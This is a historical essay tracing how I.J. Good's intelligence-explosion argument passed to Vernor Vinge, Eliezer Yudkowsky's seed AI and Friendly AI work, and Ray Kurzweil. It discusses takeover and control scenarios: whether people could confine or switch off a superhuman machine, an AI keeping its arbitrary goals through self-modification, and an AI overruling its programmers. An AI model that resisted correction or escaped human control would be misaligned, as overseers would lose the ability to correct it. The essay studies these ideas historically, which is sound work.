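Vinge's later remarks also suggest that he did not start from Good's paper. He told Blaschke, "I've discovered that a statistician named I.J. Good had a paper" on the subject, and said Good did a very clear-cut job with the ideas. In the 2001 interview he said that NASA had asked him for a talk in 1992 or 1993, and that for the resulting essay he also tried to look at precursors.

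*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) contains one piece of evidence that points the other way. In it Vinge credited Good with a "Meta-Golden Rule", which he paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He could not find where Good had published the rule, so he asked readers for help in the notes. He said he clearly remembered hearing about it sometime in the 1960s. If he was right, he had known Good's name for more than a decade when he wrote the *Omni* column. But the rule is a different idea from the explosion, and it is probably not in the 1965 paper, since Vinge had gone through that paper by 1993 and still could not trace the rule. After so long, he may also have misremembered whose rule it was.

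Vinge may have met the argument second-hand. In an interview with Richard Marshall, he named Arthur C. Clarke, Poul Anderson and Isaac Asimov as his great inspirations for ideas about mind (Marshall, *time will tell*). Clarke's *Playboy* essay had presented Good's argument and credited him, and Minsky, who had at least heard of Good, wrote the afterword to Vinge's novella *True Names*. No evidence links Vinge to the Clarke essay in particular, and he thought that people who think about technical progress mostly arrive at the idea on their own.

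Vinge had probably not read all of Good's paper even by 1993. He annotated his 1993 essay in 2003, and in those notes, which appear in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he wrote that he "took a close look at this paper" while preparing them and found it even more insightful than the passage he had quoted. Good had suggested that a partnership between people and machines might come before the ultraintelligent machine. He had also proposed human-computer chess teams, with the starting positions shuffled. Vinge proposed such teams in 1993 without mentioning Good in connection with them. He credited others generously elsewhere in the essay, so the simplest explanation is that he didn't know Good had already proposed them.

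Most likely, Vinge heard something about Good in the 1960s, wrote the 1983 column without the paper, found the famous paragraph while preparing his NASA talk, and read the rest of the paper around 2003.

### The 1993 argument

Vinge presented "The Coming Technological Singularity" at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored on 30 and 31 March 1993. *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly changed version that winter, and the essay was soon circulating online. Vinge already had a following there. In *Singular Visionary*, his *Wired* interview with Vinge, Kelly wrote that many internet veterans counted *True Names* as a seminal influence.

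The essay names four ways in which people might create greater-than-human intelligence:

- Computers "wake up" and are superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, wake up as one such entity.
- The link between person and computer becomes so close that the user counts as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

Only the first is Good's. Vinge's own first story had been about raising an animal's intelligence, so the wider list came naturally to him.

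Vinge's argument about machines started with one that merely equals a person, whereas Good had defined one that already far surpasses everyone. Vinge had "little doubt" that people could build more intelligent machines shortly afterwards. He repeated this to Kelly in a remark recorded in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, calling the step from human-level machines to superhuman ones "only a small leap". Good had made the same step with his double-cost guess in reply to Bowden. Vinge gave no cost estimate and no more argument than Good had.

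Vinge then described the runaway in more general terms than Good had. He wrote that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, there seems no reason why progress would not include creating still more intelligent entities, "on a still-shorter time scale". Good's paragraph requires a machine that designs machines, while Vinge's version would also apply to people who use amplified minds to build better amplifiers.

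The shorter time scale is an addition, since Good's paragraph doesn't include one. Suppose the first generation takes ten years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Then 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … adds up to 20, so any number of generations fits into 20 years. (If each takes a fraction *s* of the time of the last, the total is 10/(1 − *s*) years.) If every generation adds 20 points to a first machine that scores 100, intelligence passes any given level before the twentieth year. If each gain is half the last, the total still levels off at 140, only sooner. Speeding up the generations therefore turns steady gains into an explosion, but it doesn't raise the limit when gains shrink this quickly.

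Vinge argued for the speed-up by analogy. Animals solve problems about as fast as natural selection does, because each trial has to happen in the world. People can run trials in their heads, which makes them thousands of times faster at many problems. Machines that ran such simulations much faster would gain a similar lead over people. The analogy is persuasive for mathematics or software, where thinking is most of the work, but weaker for anything that needs a new factory or a long experiment, because those trials still have to happen in the world.

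Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave dates because Charles Platt, another science fiction writer, had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within thirty years. He based the range mainly on the growth of computing power. He reported on an August 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of supercomputers, where most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in 10 to 40 years. One minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assume, so the gap could be a factor of ten billion. If this second group was right, Vinge thought, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and there might never be a Singularity.

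Vinge quoted Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century without commenting on it, though his own forecast range was 2005 to 2030. In 2003 he still thought that range reasonable.

### Von Neumann's "singularity"

Vinge's essay also includes an earlier use of the word "singularity." In a 1958 tribute to John von Neumann, who had died the year before, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever-accelerating progress of technology. Ulam wrote that the human race seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity" in its history, after which life as people knew it could not go on.

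By Vinge's own account, Ulam's phrase was one of the precursors he found in 1992 or 1993, a decade after he had used the word "singularity" on a panel and in print. Writers often treat it as the source of his term anyway. The image in his *Omni* column comes from physics, not from Ulam's phrase. Mathematicians read the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*, so Vinge could have seen Ulam's tribute there earlier and forgotten it, but there is no evidence that he did.

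Von Neumann seemed to Vinge to be thinking of ordinary progress that becomes too fast to follow, whereas for Vinge the essential thing was the creation of minds greater than human. Without them, he thought, there would be a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. He went further in 2008, telling Orban that progress too fast to understand probably will not happen unless people make or become something smarter than humans.

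Vinge (2005), in the slides for a talk, explained a singularity as a place where some regular behaviour breaks down. Nothing need become infinite, although many readers take the word to mean that. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term in mathematics, for a point near which a function neither settles down to a value nor just grows without limit, but takes on almost every value over and over. Ulam may not have meant the phrase so exactly, but it is quite a good picture of a future that people cannot extrapolate into, though a poor one of a smooth exponential curve.

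### Did Good miss the "most disturbing consequences"?

After the quotation, Vinge wrote that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway" but did not "pursue its most disturbing consequences". He argued that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humankind's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

Vinge's comment is fair to the paragraph he had just quoted, where Good dealt with control only in a subordinate clause, the docility proviso. It is nearly fair to the whole 1965 paper, in which Good wrote that the human race might become redundant and that the machine's value might turn out to be negative, but did not follow either thought very far. It is wrong about Good's work as a whole. Good had raised the extermination of the human race in a 1959 report for IBM, and in a 1970 article he had explained why being able to switch the machine off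 would not be enough. Few people had read either, so Vinge can hardly be blamed for missing them, but his readers came away thinking that Good had understood the mechanism without seeing that it was dangerous.

Vinge's animal comparison also proves less than he wanted. Rabbits did not design people, whereas a machine's builders have some influence over what it will care about, and Good's proviso depends on their using that influence well. A critic of the proviso needs a reason to think the builders will fail, or will be unable to tell whether they have succeeded. The difference in intelligence makes failure more serious and may make success harder to check, but it doesn't by itself show that either problem will occur.

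Vinge doubted more generally that people could keep a superhuman machine safely confined, and he described the engineer Eric Drexler's proposals for doing so as Good's machine "with a dose of caution". This is a little unfair to Good, who had included a caution of his own in the docility clause, which Vinge had quoted in full a few pages earlier.

The Meta-Golden Rule complicates the criticism further, because it is about the situation Vinge accused Good of not pursuing. People who follow an ordinary golden rule may benefit from it, since a neighbour they treat well may return the favour. Under Good's rule, the inferiors have little to offer in return, and the superiors have made no promise. Being kind to chimpanzees does not cause a superhuman machine to be kind to people. Vinge saw this difficulty, and reported that most of his friends did not believe in the rule because its benefit is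 so hard to state. He answered that if people managed to follow it, that "might say something about the plausibility of such kindness in this universe". On this view, human kindness towards weaker minds is evidence about how strong minds behave. It would be rather weak evidence, since it comes from one species with its own evolutionary history, and the human record with animals is not encouraging.

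Vinge returned to the rule near the end of the essay, as an early hint of an ethics for the new era. The *Whole Earth Review* version, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), leaves out both passages and the remark about Drexler's caution, but keeps the quotation from Good and the criticism that he had not pursued the consequences.

### What Vinge added

Vinge's most influential addition was the claim that people cannot see past the event. Good had touched on this in his opening summary, where he asked about the principles behind later machines, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" (Good). In his conclusions he wrote more strongly that the intelligence explosion "will transform society in an unimaginable way" (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). Vinge's quotation joins the early paragraph to a sentence from the conclusions but stops just before these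 words, leaving out the line in Good that came closest to Vinge's own main idea.

Vinge turned Good's remark into the definition. He explained to Orban that a goldfish could not understand an interview, and that people would be in the same position with minds that much greater than their own. He conceded that the point might be moot if people became smarter along the way, which is roughly what Moravec had told him in 1982.

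Vinge called the post-Singularity world unknowable but then described it at some length, with minds that merge, copy themselves and communicate at very high speeds. He also thought that physical extinction was possible. He did not resolve this difficulty. It is more defensible to claim only that people cannot predict how a much cleverer mind will get what it wants. If they know something about what it wants, they can still predict something about the result. Good's proviso that the machine be docile requires at least that much foresight, because docility is no use as a safeguard if nobody can tell what it would lead to.

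Vinge also argued that if the Singularity can happen, it will, even if every government in the world understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, he wrote, so a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. Good had said that people ought to build the machine, but Vinge thought they would build it whether or not anyone thought they should.

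The argument is strong against a ban by one country. It is weaker against an agreement that all the leading countries can monitor, because "someone else" would then have to escape notice and have the means to do the work. It also implies that delay is worthless, although Vinge thought the speed of the transition mattered greatly. In the 2003 notes he distinguished a "hard takeoff" lasting a few hundred hours from a "soft takeoff" lasting decades, and thought that only the second left much room for planning. By his own reasoning, a few extra years might be worth having.

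Vinge's last addition was intelligence amplification, or IA, the enhancement of human minds through computers and networks. He thought it a much easier route than building a mind from scratch, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in developing the human mind. He wrote that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test. He proposed better interfaces, software to help groups think together, and using the internet as a combined human and machine tool. He thought the internet project might lead to the Singularity before anything else on his list.

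Good saw people working closely with machines as a stage on the way to the ultraintelligent machine, while Vinge thought the partnership might itself be the end point. He had hoped this route would also be clearly safer, but admitted that he could not show it. Amplifying human intelligence might create a sinister elite, and human beings carry millions of years of evolved aggression. A mind built from nothing "might possibly be a much more benign entity", he wrote, which leaves the choice between the two routes open.

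### What he left out

Vinge took one paragraph and one forecast from Good's paper and left out nearly everything else, including the subassembly theory, the theory of meaning and the calculation in megakeynes. The transcription in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* shows that Good's paragraph continues past the docility proviso. Good found it curious that people made the point so seldom outside science fiction, and added that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously. Vinge did not quote these remarks in his essay, although they would have supported his own comment there that science fiction writers had perhaps felt the first concrete impact of the coming change.

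The more important omission is Good's first sentence, that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Vinge was also concerned with survival, and subtitled his essay "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era", but he presented the machine as the threat. Readers who knew Good only through this essay would not learn that he had argued for building the machine soon.

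Vinge later moved some way towards Good's position, though he still did not claim that people need an ultraintelligent machine to survive. In 2005 he described the Singularity as the most likely non-catastrophic scenario on the horizon, and worried about the many ways a species living in one small place could meet with disaster first. He told Marshall that the Singularity would probably be a very good thing for humanity, and that the main goal was to avoid disasters such as nuclear war and make progress as safe as possible.

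## Yudkowsky's seed AI and the founding of the Singularity Institute, 1996 to 2001

Yudkowsky discovered the idea of the Singularity in a library copy of Vinge's collection *True Names and Other Dangers*. He recalled the experience in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998), a post to the Extropians, an email list of technological optimists. On page 47 he read that history would reach "a kind of singularity", where extrapolation breaks down and the world passes beyond human understanding. He first thought that Vinge was right, and then, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

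The passage that recruited Yudkowsky contains nothing that would lead a reader to Good. It appeared in a 1987 collection and closely follows Vinge's 1983 column in *Omni*. Vinge was not yet quoting Good when he wrote it, and seems to have looked up Good's paper only around 1992.

### "Staring into the Singularity"

A few months after reading Vinge, Yudkowsky, then 17, put an essay called "Staring into the Singularity" on the web. Yudkowsky (1996) announced it to the list on 18 November in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*. He described it as an attempt to drive home "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human", which he said made it futile to discuss life after the Singularity. The essay also offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. He mentioned neither Vinge nor Good in the announcement.

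The essay's original 1996 text is harder to establish, because Yudkowsky kept revising it. In the comments under *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications*, on the discussion site LessWrong, one reader wondered why an essay from 1996 mentioned an institute founded in 2000. Another replied that the earliest version they could find dated from 2000. Checking whether the original credited Vinge or Good would require an older copy.

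Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes the opening of a later version. It starts from the observation that computing speed doubles every two years, then changes this to two years "of work", and then to two "subjective years of work". If machines do the work, a machine that thinks twice as fast gets through two subjective years in one calendar year. So the first doubling after machines match people takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, is four years, by which time there would have been infinitely many doublings. Yudkowsky estimated that hardware would match the human brain in 2021, and added that he would like to do it sooner.

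Yudkowsky's argument requires machines to become faster but not cleverer. Solomonoff had published a more careful version in 1985, which included the cost of the machines and a warning about the infinity that results. Yudkowsky assumes that every doubling of speed takes the same amount of thought. Like Vinge's analogy with animals, his argument also leaves out the work that has to be done in the physical world.

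### What the Extropians discussed

lukeprog dates the list to 1991 and adds that its members agreed to keep their early discussions private. Publishing those years would require permission from everyone involved. The public archive starts in 1996, so if members talked about Good when Vinge's essay appeared in 1993, the record is closed.

In September 1998 the list held a "Singularity Colloquium" on Vinge's idea. Yudkowsky's own comment was limited to 1,500 words, so he wrote a much longer reply, *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998). In it he answered Max More, the philosopher who co-founded the Extropy Institute, the economist Robin Hanson, and several others, including Nick Bostrom, whose name he spelled "Bostrum". The circle was so small that Yudkowsky and Bostrom, two of the people who later did most to spread Good's argument, were arguing about Vinge's on the same email list.

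Much of the argument concerned whether people could understand what came after the Singularity. Damien Sullivan held that a human brain is a general-purpose computer, so a person with enough paper and time could work through any process, including a superintelligent one. Yudkowsky replied that a person could work through a process without understanding it, just as a dog trained to push the tokens of a computation around would learn nothing about the computation. He argued that a process might have 10¹⁸ states, while the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, so nobody could hold all of it in mind.

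He won that exchange but conceded that the behaviour people would see from such minds might still follow a few simple rules, and said he might even bet on it. If so, he had been wrong to announce two years earlier that discussing life after the Singularity was futile.

Most people in this discussion had probably read Good's famous paragraph by then as a quotation in Vinge's 1993 essay, which was online and included the docility proviso. The full paper went online in 1999, and the archive should in principle show whether members then began to discuss it. Searches for Good's name find no posts from before or after that date, but this is weak evidence because the site that hosted the archive barred search engines from indexing it. They could not cover it until 2012, when Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had been on the list, set up a copy. The first citation of Good in this circle is therefore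 still unidentified, and finding it would mean going through the full text of the archive.

Yudkowsky's writing from 1998 gives a better clue, and it uses Vinge's vocabulary. He called a superhuman mind a "Power", said a machine that escapes its limits will "Transcend", and called the reasons such minds might leave people alone "Zone Barriers", after the zones in *A Fire Upon the Deep*. He listed sixteen of these and matched many to a science fiction novel. He also spent pages on how much improvement each gain in intelligence makes possible. Good's paragraph doesn't address that question, and someone following his argument would more likely have left it out too.

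### How a seed AI works

On 7 September 1998, Yudkowsky announced "Coding a Transhuman AI", a 210-kilobyte document that he considered about half finished. In *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* (1998), he gave it several alternative titles, including "The Art of Seed AIs" and "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps".

The term "seed AI" is his, according to LessWrong's page *Seed AI*. In a November 1999 post to the list, Yudkowsky defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. The process runs like this:

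1. Programmers write a program that can read and understand its own design. It can be much less intelligent than a person in other respects.
2. The program finds a change that would make it work better, and makes the change.
3. The improved program is better at understanding designs, including its own, so it finds a change that the earlier version would have missed.
4. It repeats this until it reaches the limits of its hardware, or becomes clever enough to create "rapid infrastructure", by which Yudkowsky meant nanotechnology, and so to make better hardware for itself.

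In the first ending in step 4, a seed AI on fixed hardware eventually runs out of improvements to make. What happens next depends on whether it is by then intelligent enough to get more hardware.

Unlike a seed AI, which changes itself, Good's machine builds a separate successor, and it is already ultraintelligent when the process starts. Good expected people to design the first ultraintelligent machine with the help of a theory of the brain, and such machines to design the rest. Yudkowsky wanted the machine to help with its own design from the beginning. He put this most clearly in a later paper for an academic collection, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which argued that once an AI has any intelligence, however primitive, that intelligence "becomes a tool" for building more (Yudkowsky, 2002).

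Good defined his machine as surpassing human intelligence from the start, so he needed only one guess, about doubling the cost, to explain how it would get past the human range. Yudkowsky had to explain how a program would advance through that range and why it would not stop on the way.

The two machines also raise different worries about control. In Good's version, a docile machine may build successors that are not docile. Yudkowsky's seed AI changes itself instead of building a successor, and nobody can be sure that it will keep its original goals after a thousand changes, even if it starts out docile.

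A seed AI would also take less money to build than Good's machine, which he expected to be hard to fund. The program would do most of the design itself, so a small group with little money could hope to write one. A nonprofit run by a self-taught programmer made very little sense as a way to build Good's machine, but it was at least worth trying as a way to write a seed AI, if the theory was right.

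So far the field has gone more in Good's direction, with models helping to build their successors. A language model consists mostly of billions of learned numbers, which neither the model nor its makers can read the way a programmer reads code. A model can more easily improve the program that trains its successor.

### Plateaus and breakthroughs

Max More had no doubt that people would eventually build AI as intelligent as themselves, but he doubted that vastly superior minds would immediately follow. He noted that most people to whom Vinge presented the idea doubted human-level AI but accepted the jump to superhuman AI. Vinge had supported this step with little more than confidence. Yudkowsky called More's objection the best anyone had raised and said that trying to answer it led him to write "Coding a Transhuman AI".

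His answer, the core of which also went to the list as *Human AI to superhuman*, relates three quantities:

- *Power* is the hardware available, which stays roughly fixed in the short run.
- *Efficiency* is how much intelligence the program gets out of that hardware.
- *Intelligence* is the result, and it determines how well the program can improve its own efficiency.

Yudkowsky did not choose a formula, but the simplest one, intelligence as efficiency times power, shows how the trajectory works. Suppose a program has an efficiency of 1 on hardware of power 100, so its intelligence is 100. Suppose also that each extra point of intelligence lets it find improvements worth 0.008 of efficiency. If its programmers give it a first gain of 10 points, it finds 0.08 of efficiency, which is worth 8 points. Those 8 points lead to another 6.4, then 5.12, and so on. The gains add up to 50 and the program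 stops at 150. Yudkowsky called this a bottleneck. (He wrote that the series of gains then "sums to zero", but it is the gains that shrink to zero, and their sum is a finite number.)

If the same program runs on twice the hardware, an extra point of intelligence still improves its efficiency by 0.008, but this now adds 1.6 points, so each gain is larger than the one before. The threshold between shrinking and growing gains is the same as in the table for Good's machines. Yudkowsky called the level at which a program crosses it the "Transcend Point". He concluded that raw power might matter as much as the quality of the design, and that the right amount of hardware could produce a plateau almost anywhere.

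Yudkowsky thought the plateau would most likely come early, below human level, when the program could speed up its existing parts but did not yet understand its own architecture. A program at that stage can "only optimize optimizers", he wrote, and cannot give itself a new ability. His example was Lenat's Eurisko, which could not program itself for new kinds of problem. Once the program understood its architecture, he expected "a sharp snap upwards" that would carry it through the human range without stopping and leave it clever enough to design new hardware.

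Yudkowsky also argued, on More's behalf, for a plateau at exactly the human level. The argument was that all humans are about equally intelligent, so perhaps something stops every mind at that point. His own "Algernon's Law", which he had announced alongside the 1996 essay, seemed to support this. It holds that any simple enhancement of the human mind must be a net evolutionary disadvantage, presumably because evolution would otherwise have made it already. He admitted that his own law had been turned against him.

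He replied that genes set up the process that wires the brain, and a person's intelligence plays no part in it. So human history has no example of a mind that redesigned itself and then got stuck. Brains also stopped growing partly because they use a lot of energy, which isn't evidence of a limit on computers. This is a good reply to the claim that the human level is a universal limit, but it only removes a reason to expect a plateau there and isn't evidence that a program would surpass that level.

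His second reply was that a human-level AI would combine people's general understanding with a computer's speed and accuracy at simple operations, so it would not really be at human level. He imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov joined to the chess computer Deep Blue, able to wonder how to get a queen to a certain square and have a million moves checked while he blinked. An AI could also have a sense for computer code, like human sight, and would spot bugs as easily as a person sees that a chair is upside down. This argument, which has no counterpart in Good's work, is a better reason to expect rapid progress at the human level than Good's guess about doubling the cost.

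Yudkowsky also argued that the less efficient the first seed AI was, the larger the breakthrough would be. If it needed a hundred times the brain's computing power just to reach a crude, half-conscious state, then once it learned to be as efficient as the brain, its old self would fit into 1% of the hardware. The other 99% would be free, allowing an enormous jump in intelligence. If the first design instead ran on a tenth of the brain's power, it would have no spare capacity and might stay at human level for years while hardware improved, though he thought this would take ten years at most.

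He subtitled it "A Series of Educated Guesses", which is fair, because the analysis depends on how much efficiency each added point of machine intelligence would yield, and no one had measured that. But he did state what would have to be true for More to be right, and he said several times that More might be.

### The Singularitarians and the institute

By 1999 Yudkowsky wanted less discussion and more work. The Extropians list drew complaints that it had too little about practical matters, too many poor posts, and nobody with the resources to do anything. In April he announced a second list, in *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999), for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". He would approve each member himself. He explained that the movement had more brains than money, so he would relax the standards of dedication for "any random millionaire" with a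 slight interest.

The new list's rules banned discussion of philosophy, ethics and morality, though members could briefly cite an ethical principle against a specific proposal. The rules also banned debate about whether a given future was desirable in principle. Yudkowsky referred anyone with such questions back to the Extropians. He credited neither Vinge nor Good in the announcement.

In June 1999 a list member named Emlyn O'Regan asked Yudkowsky whether he had started building a seed AI. Yudkowsky answered in *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept* (1999) that he had been thinking about it a lot, since it was his life's goal, but first had to make sure there was an Internet capable of running it and programmers capable of writing it. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) turned this into a strategy, proposing an AI industry and an institution to lead the way.

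In May 2000 Yudkowsky released a new version of his design, *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (Yudkowsky 2000), with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." In July he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Atkins. He added a note to the plan saying that much of it was now obsolete, that the institute might not need an AI industry after all, and that it did not intend to develop its program as open source.

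The institute's theory of AI appeared in 2001 as "General Intelligence and Seed AI". Its first practical goals were modest compared with its ambition. In *Milestones for GISAI*, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote that the parts of the program had to work first in isolation and then together to produce a single "choreographed" thought, meaning one whose every step the programmers had worked out in advance.

The 2002 paper gives the reasoning behind such a program. Yudkowsky complained that AI researchers suffered from "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence. He believed intelligence needed many specialised, interdependent parts, arranged in five levels: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Evolution had to build each part for some immediate advantage and reached general intelligence late. Human designers can plan ahead, so they could start with a complete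 but "imbecilic" mind and let it help with the rest. He thought little of neural networks, and joked that their makers should have claimed only to be copying an earthworm.

This approach has held up less well than Good's guess about the hardware. Current systems are very large neural networks trained with a fairly simple general method, and nobody designed their senses and concepts part by part. The institute never produced a seed AI.

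### From automatic ethics to Friendly AI

Yudkowsky's thinking changed most on safety over these years. In the 1998 post about Vinge's book, he recalled that in 1996 he had been sure "the Powers will be ethical", and had taken this to mean that he would survive and become a Power himself.

By 1998 Yudkowsky still believed that superintelligent minds would do what was right, but he now thought it might be right to take people apart for their atoms. He reduced humanity's prospects to three questions: whether such minds would need atoms for anything, whether they would think humans valuable, and, if they did, whether they would upgrade people by force. If they needed atoms and placed no value on humans, everyone would die. He said he saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions, and that the arguments changed every month.

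He was confident about ethics because he held that moral questions have true answers and that a mind that keeps redesigning itself will tend to lose goals that have no justification. An arbitrary goal would fade out at some stage and not come back, because nothing supports it, while the mind could always rediscover a goal that follows from the truth. He estimated an 85% chance that justified goals were certain to win past some level of intelligence.

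The weak point is the assumption that a mind which edits itself has no reason to protect its arbitrary goals. A machine that wants to make paperclips will expect fewer paperclips if it stops wanting them, so it has a reason to keep that goal through every change. A mind can also know what people consider right without being moved by it.

At the time, however, the belief made speed look like the responsible choice. Yudkowsky argued that if life has a meaning, a superintelligence is the most likely to find it, and if life has none, we lose nothing by trying. He added that some generation would eventually face "the choice between Singularity and extinction", so there was no point in putting it off. This claim is close to the first sentence of Good's paper, though Yudkowsky seems to have reached it independently.

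The belief also made programming a machine's goals look like the dangerous option. One of Yudkowsky's sixteen "Zone Barriers" was the possibility that superintelligent minds would have arbitrary goals, perhaps ones people had given them. He called this "totally improbable and incredibly dangerous" and warned readers not to try it.

Less than three years later, he published a nearly book-length work on how to do something very like it. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real plans, including systems far beyond human level. He now held that whether an AI turned out helpful or hostile depended on its design. It would not be naturally selfish or rebellious, because evolution had put those traits into people, and it would not be naturally kind either. Success and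 failure could both have consequences of any size, and the stake was "simply, the future of humanity".

Yudkowsky's table of contents marks regulation and giving up the technology with minus signs and selective support with a plus, but he did ask designers to be conservative in their assumptions. A cautious designer has to assume that an AI might improve enormously and very quickly, whereas a cautious forecaster assumes that progress will be slow. Yudkowsky therefore ruled out any safeguard that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because he thought it would fail in the long run. He also assumed that people could not restrain an AI by force.

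Good's docility proviso does badly by this standard. Good wanted the machine to tell people how to keep it under control, which assumes that people who had the instructions could control something much cleverer than themselves. If force wouldn't work on such a machine, the instructions would help only if it were already willing to cooperate. Yudkowsky therefore relied on the machine's goals for safety, rather than on human control. Good had done the same in his 1959 report for IBM, but there is no sign that Yudkowsky knew this.

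Friendliness has a similar difficulty. Yudkowsky described an AI that would do the friendly thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. If it told them they were all mistaken, they would have trouble telling it from a badly flawed AI. Yudkowsky presented this as an ideal, not yet a design. He wanted the AI to respect its programmers' intentions, including their intentions about when it should overrule them, but that helps only if it has understood those intentions correctly.

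He also thought safety would be a fairly small part of building a seed AI. In February 2002, Yudkowsky (2002) estimated in *Re: AI:This is how we do it* that the work would be 80% general intelligence, 10% self-improvement and 10% Friendliness. Safety had become part of the definition of a seed AI, which it had not been in 1999.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) replaced his earlier account of what a Friendly AI should aim at with roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and thought further. He predicted that the new version would last until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, then added that the insight had taken two days. In the Coming of Age sequence, a series of posts from 2008, he treated his early belief that a clever enough machine would find the right goals by itself as a serious mistake. The LessWrong timeline of his publications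 carries a warning that, to its compiler's knowledge, everything he wrote about AI before 2006 is obsolete.

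## Kurzweil's curve and Good's loop compared

While Yudkowsky was planning a seed AI, Ray Kurzweil was telling a much larger public that the Singularity would come from a trend already under way. He had reached the idea by his own route, which Kurzweil (2005) described in *The Singularity Is Near*. In the 1970s he noticed that most inventions fail because of bad timing. Inventors must design for the parts that will be available when the product is finished, so he began to model how fast computers, memory and communications were improving. During the 1990s he developed the models into a theory, the law of accelerating returns, which holds that technical progress grows exponentially because each advance helps produce the next.

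Like Good's intelligence explosion, this is a feedback loop. But on Kurzweil's account the loop has been running since life began, whereas Good's starts when a machine can design better than people can.

### Where Good appears

Kurzweil ended his first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), by predicting that machines would become as intelligent as people in the first half of the 21st century. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described people and machines growing together. He mentioned no debt to Good when he later summarised the two books, but a summary could easily leave one out. The books' indexes are the place to check.

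In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, an essay that was online by February 2001, Kurzweil (2001) gave Good one sentence in a paragraph on the history of the word "singularity". It comes between von Neumann's remark and Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*. Kurzweil wrote that Good had described an "intelligence explosion" that results when intelligent machines design their next generation "without human intervention". The phrase "without human intervention" is Kurzweil's, and he called the machines intelligent where Good had called them ultraintelligent.

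On 24 February 2001 J. R. Molloy posted the text to the Extropians list in case it disappeared from the web. Good's name had therefore reached the list through Kurzweil by then, although web searches of the archive don't find it.

Just before this history, Kurzweil asked what a thousand scientists would achieve if each were a thousand times more intelligent than today's and worked a thousand times faster. He answered that they would find ways to become even more intelligent. This is very close to Good's loop, but he did not connect it with Good.

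Good also had a connection to one of the computers on the essay's trend line, "Robinson", though Kurzweil seems not to have known it. Kurzweil credited the machine to Turing and linked it to the breaking of Enigma. In fact, Newman's section, where Good worked, used the Robinson machines against teleprinter ciphers.

In the 2005 book Kurzweil repeated the sentence about Good, added Vinge's 1983 *Omni* column to the history, and used Good's paragraph as an epigraph. The quotation ends with a full stop after "the last invention that man need ever make", where Good had a comma followed by the docility proviso. Kurzweil had probably seen the proviso, because the epigraph beside Good's comes from Vinge's 1993 essay, which quotes it, and Kurzweil's website carries that essay as *What is the Singularity?* (Vinge, 1993).

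Kurzweil may have left out Good's proviso only to shorten the quotation, but it would have fitted badly into his book. He expected people to merge with their machines, so that future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological". Nobody would then need to ask a separate machine how to control it. Later in the book he wrote that superintelligence by its nature cannot be controlled, and he placed his hopes in a tolerant society whose values the machines would share. In 2001 he had already called it an illusion that people have a hand on the plug, and Good had come to the same view of the power switch in 1970.

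Good's loop plays a smaller part in the book than in Good's own argument. Critics had told Kurzweil that technical change cannot go on accelerating because people would be unable to keep up. He replied that machines would by then be improving their own designs, so the trend could continue. In his account, machines designing machines keep an existing curve from flattening, whereas in Good's they set off the explosion. Kurzweil has Charles Darwin make the argument in one of the book's imaginary dialogues, saying that machines more intelligent than people should be able to design their own next generation.

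The sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), keeps Kurzweil's dates. Whether Good is still in it is another question for an index.

### Kurzweil and the Singularity Institute

By the time Kurzweil's 2005 book appeared, he and the institute were quoting each other. One of the book's epigraphs, about a transhuman intelligence that "launches itself into recursive self-improvement", is by Michael Anissimov. He became the institute's advocacy director in April 2004, according to Emerson (2004) in *The SIAI Voice*, the institute's first bulletin. The same bulletin carried a passage from Kurzweil's 2001 essay. Moravec and Max More read a draft of the book. One of its sections deals with protection from "unfriendly" AI, which is Yudkowsky's term.

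Kurzweil also adopted the word "Singularitarian" and made it much less demanding. Yudkowsky used it for someone who works to create greater-than-human intelligence, while Kurzweil used it for someone who understands the Singularity and has thought about what it implies for their own life. His website, KurzweilAI, reported the launch of the institute's blog in May 2007 (*Singularity Institute Blog Launched*, 2007), and he sat on the institute's board from 2007 to 2010.

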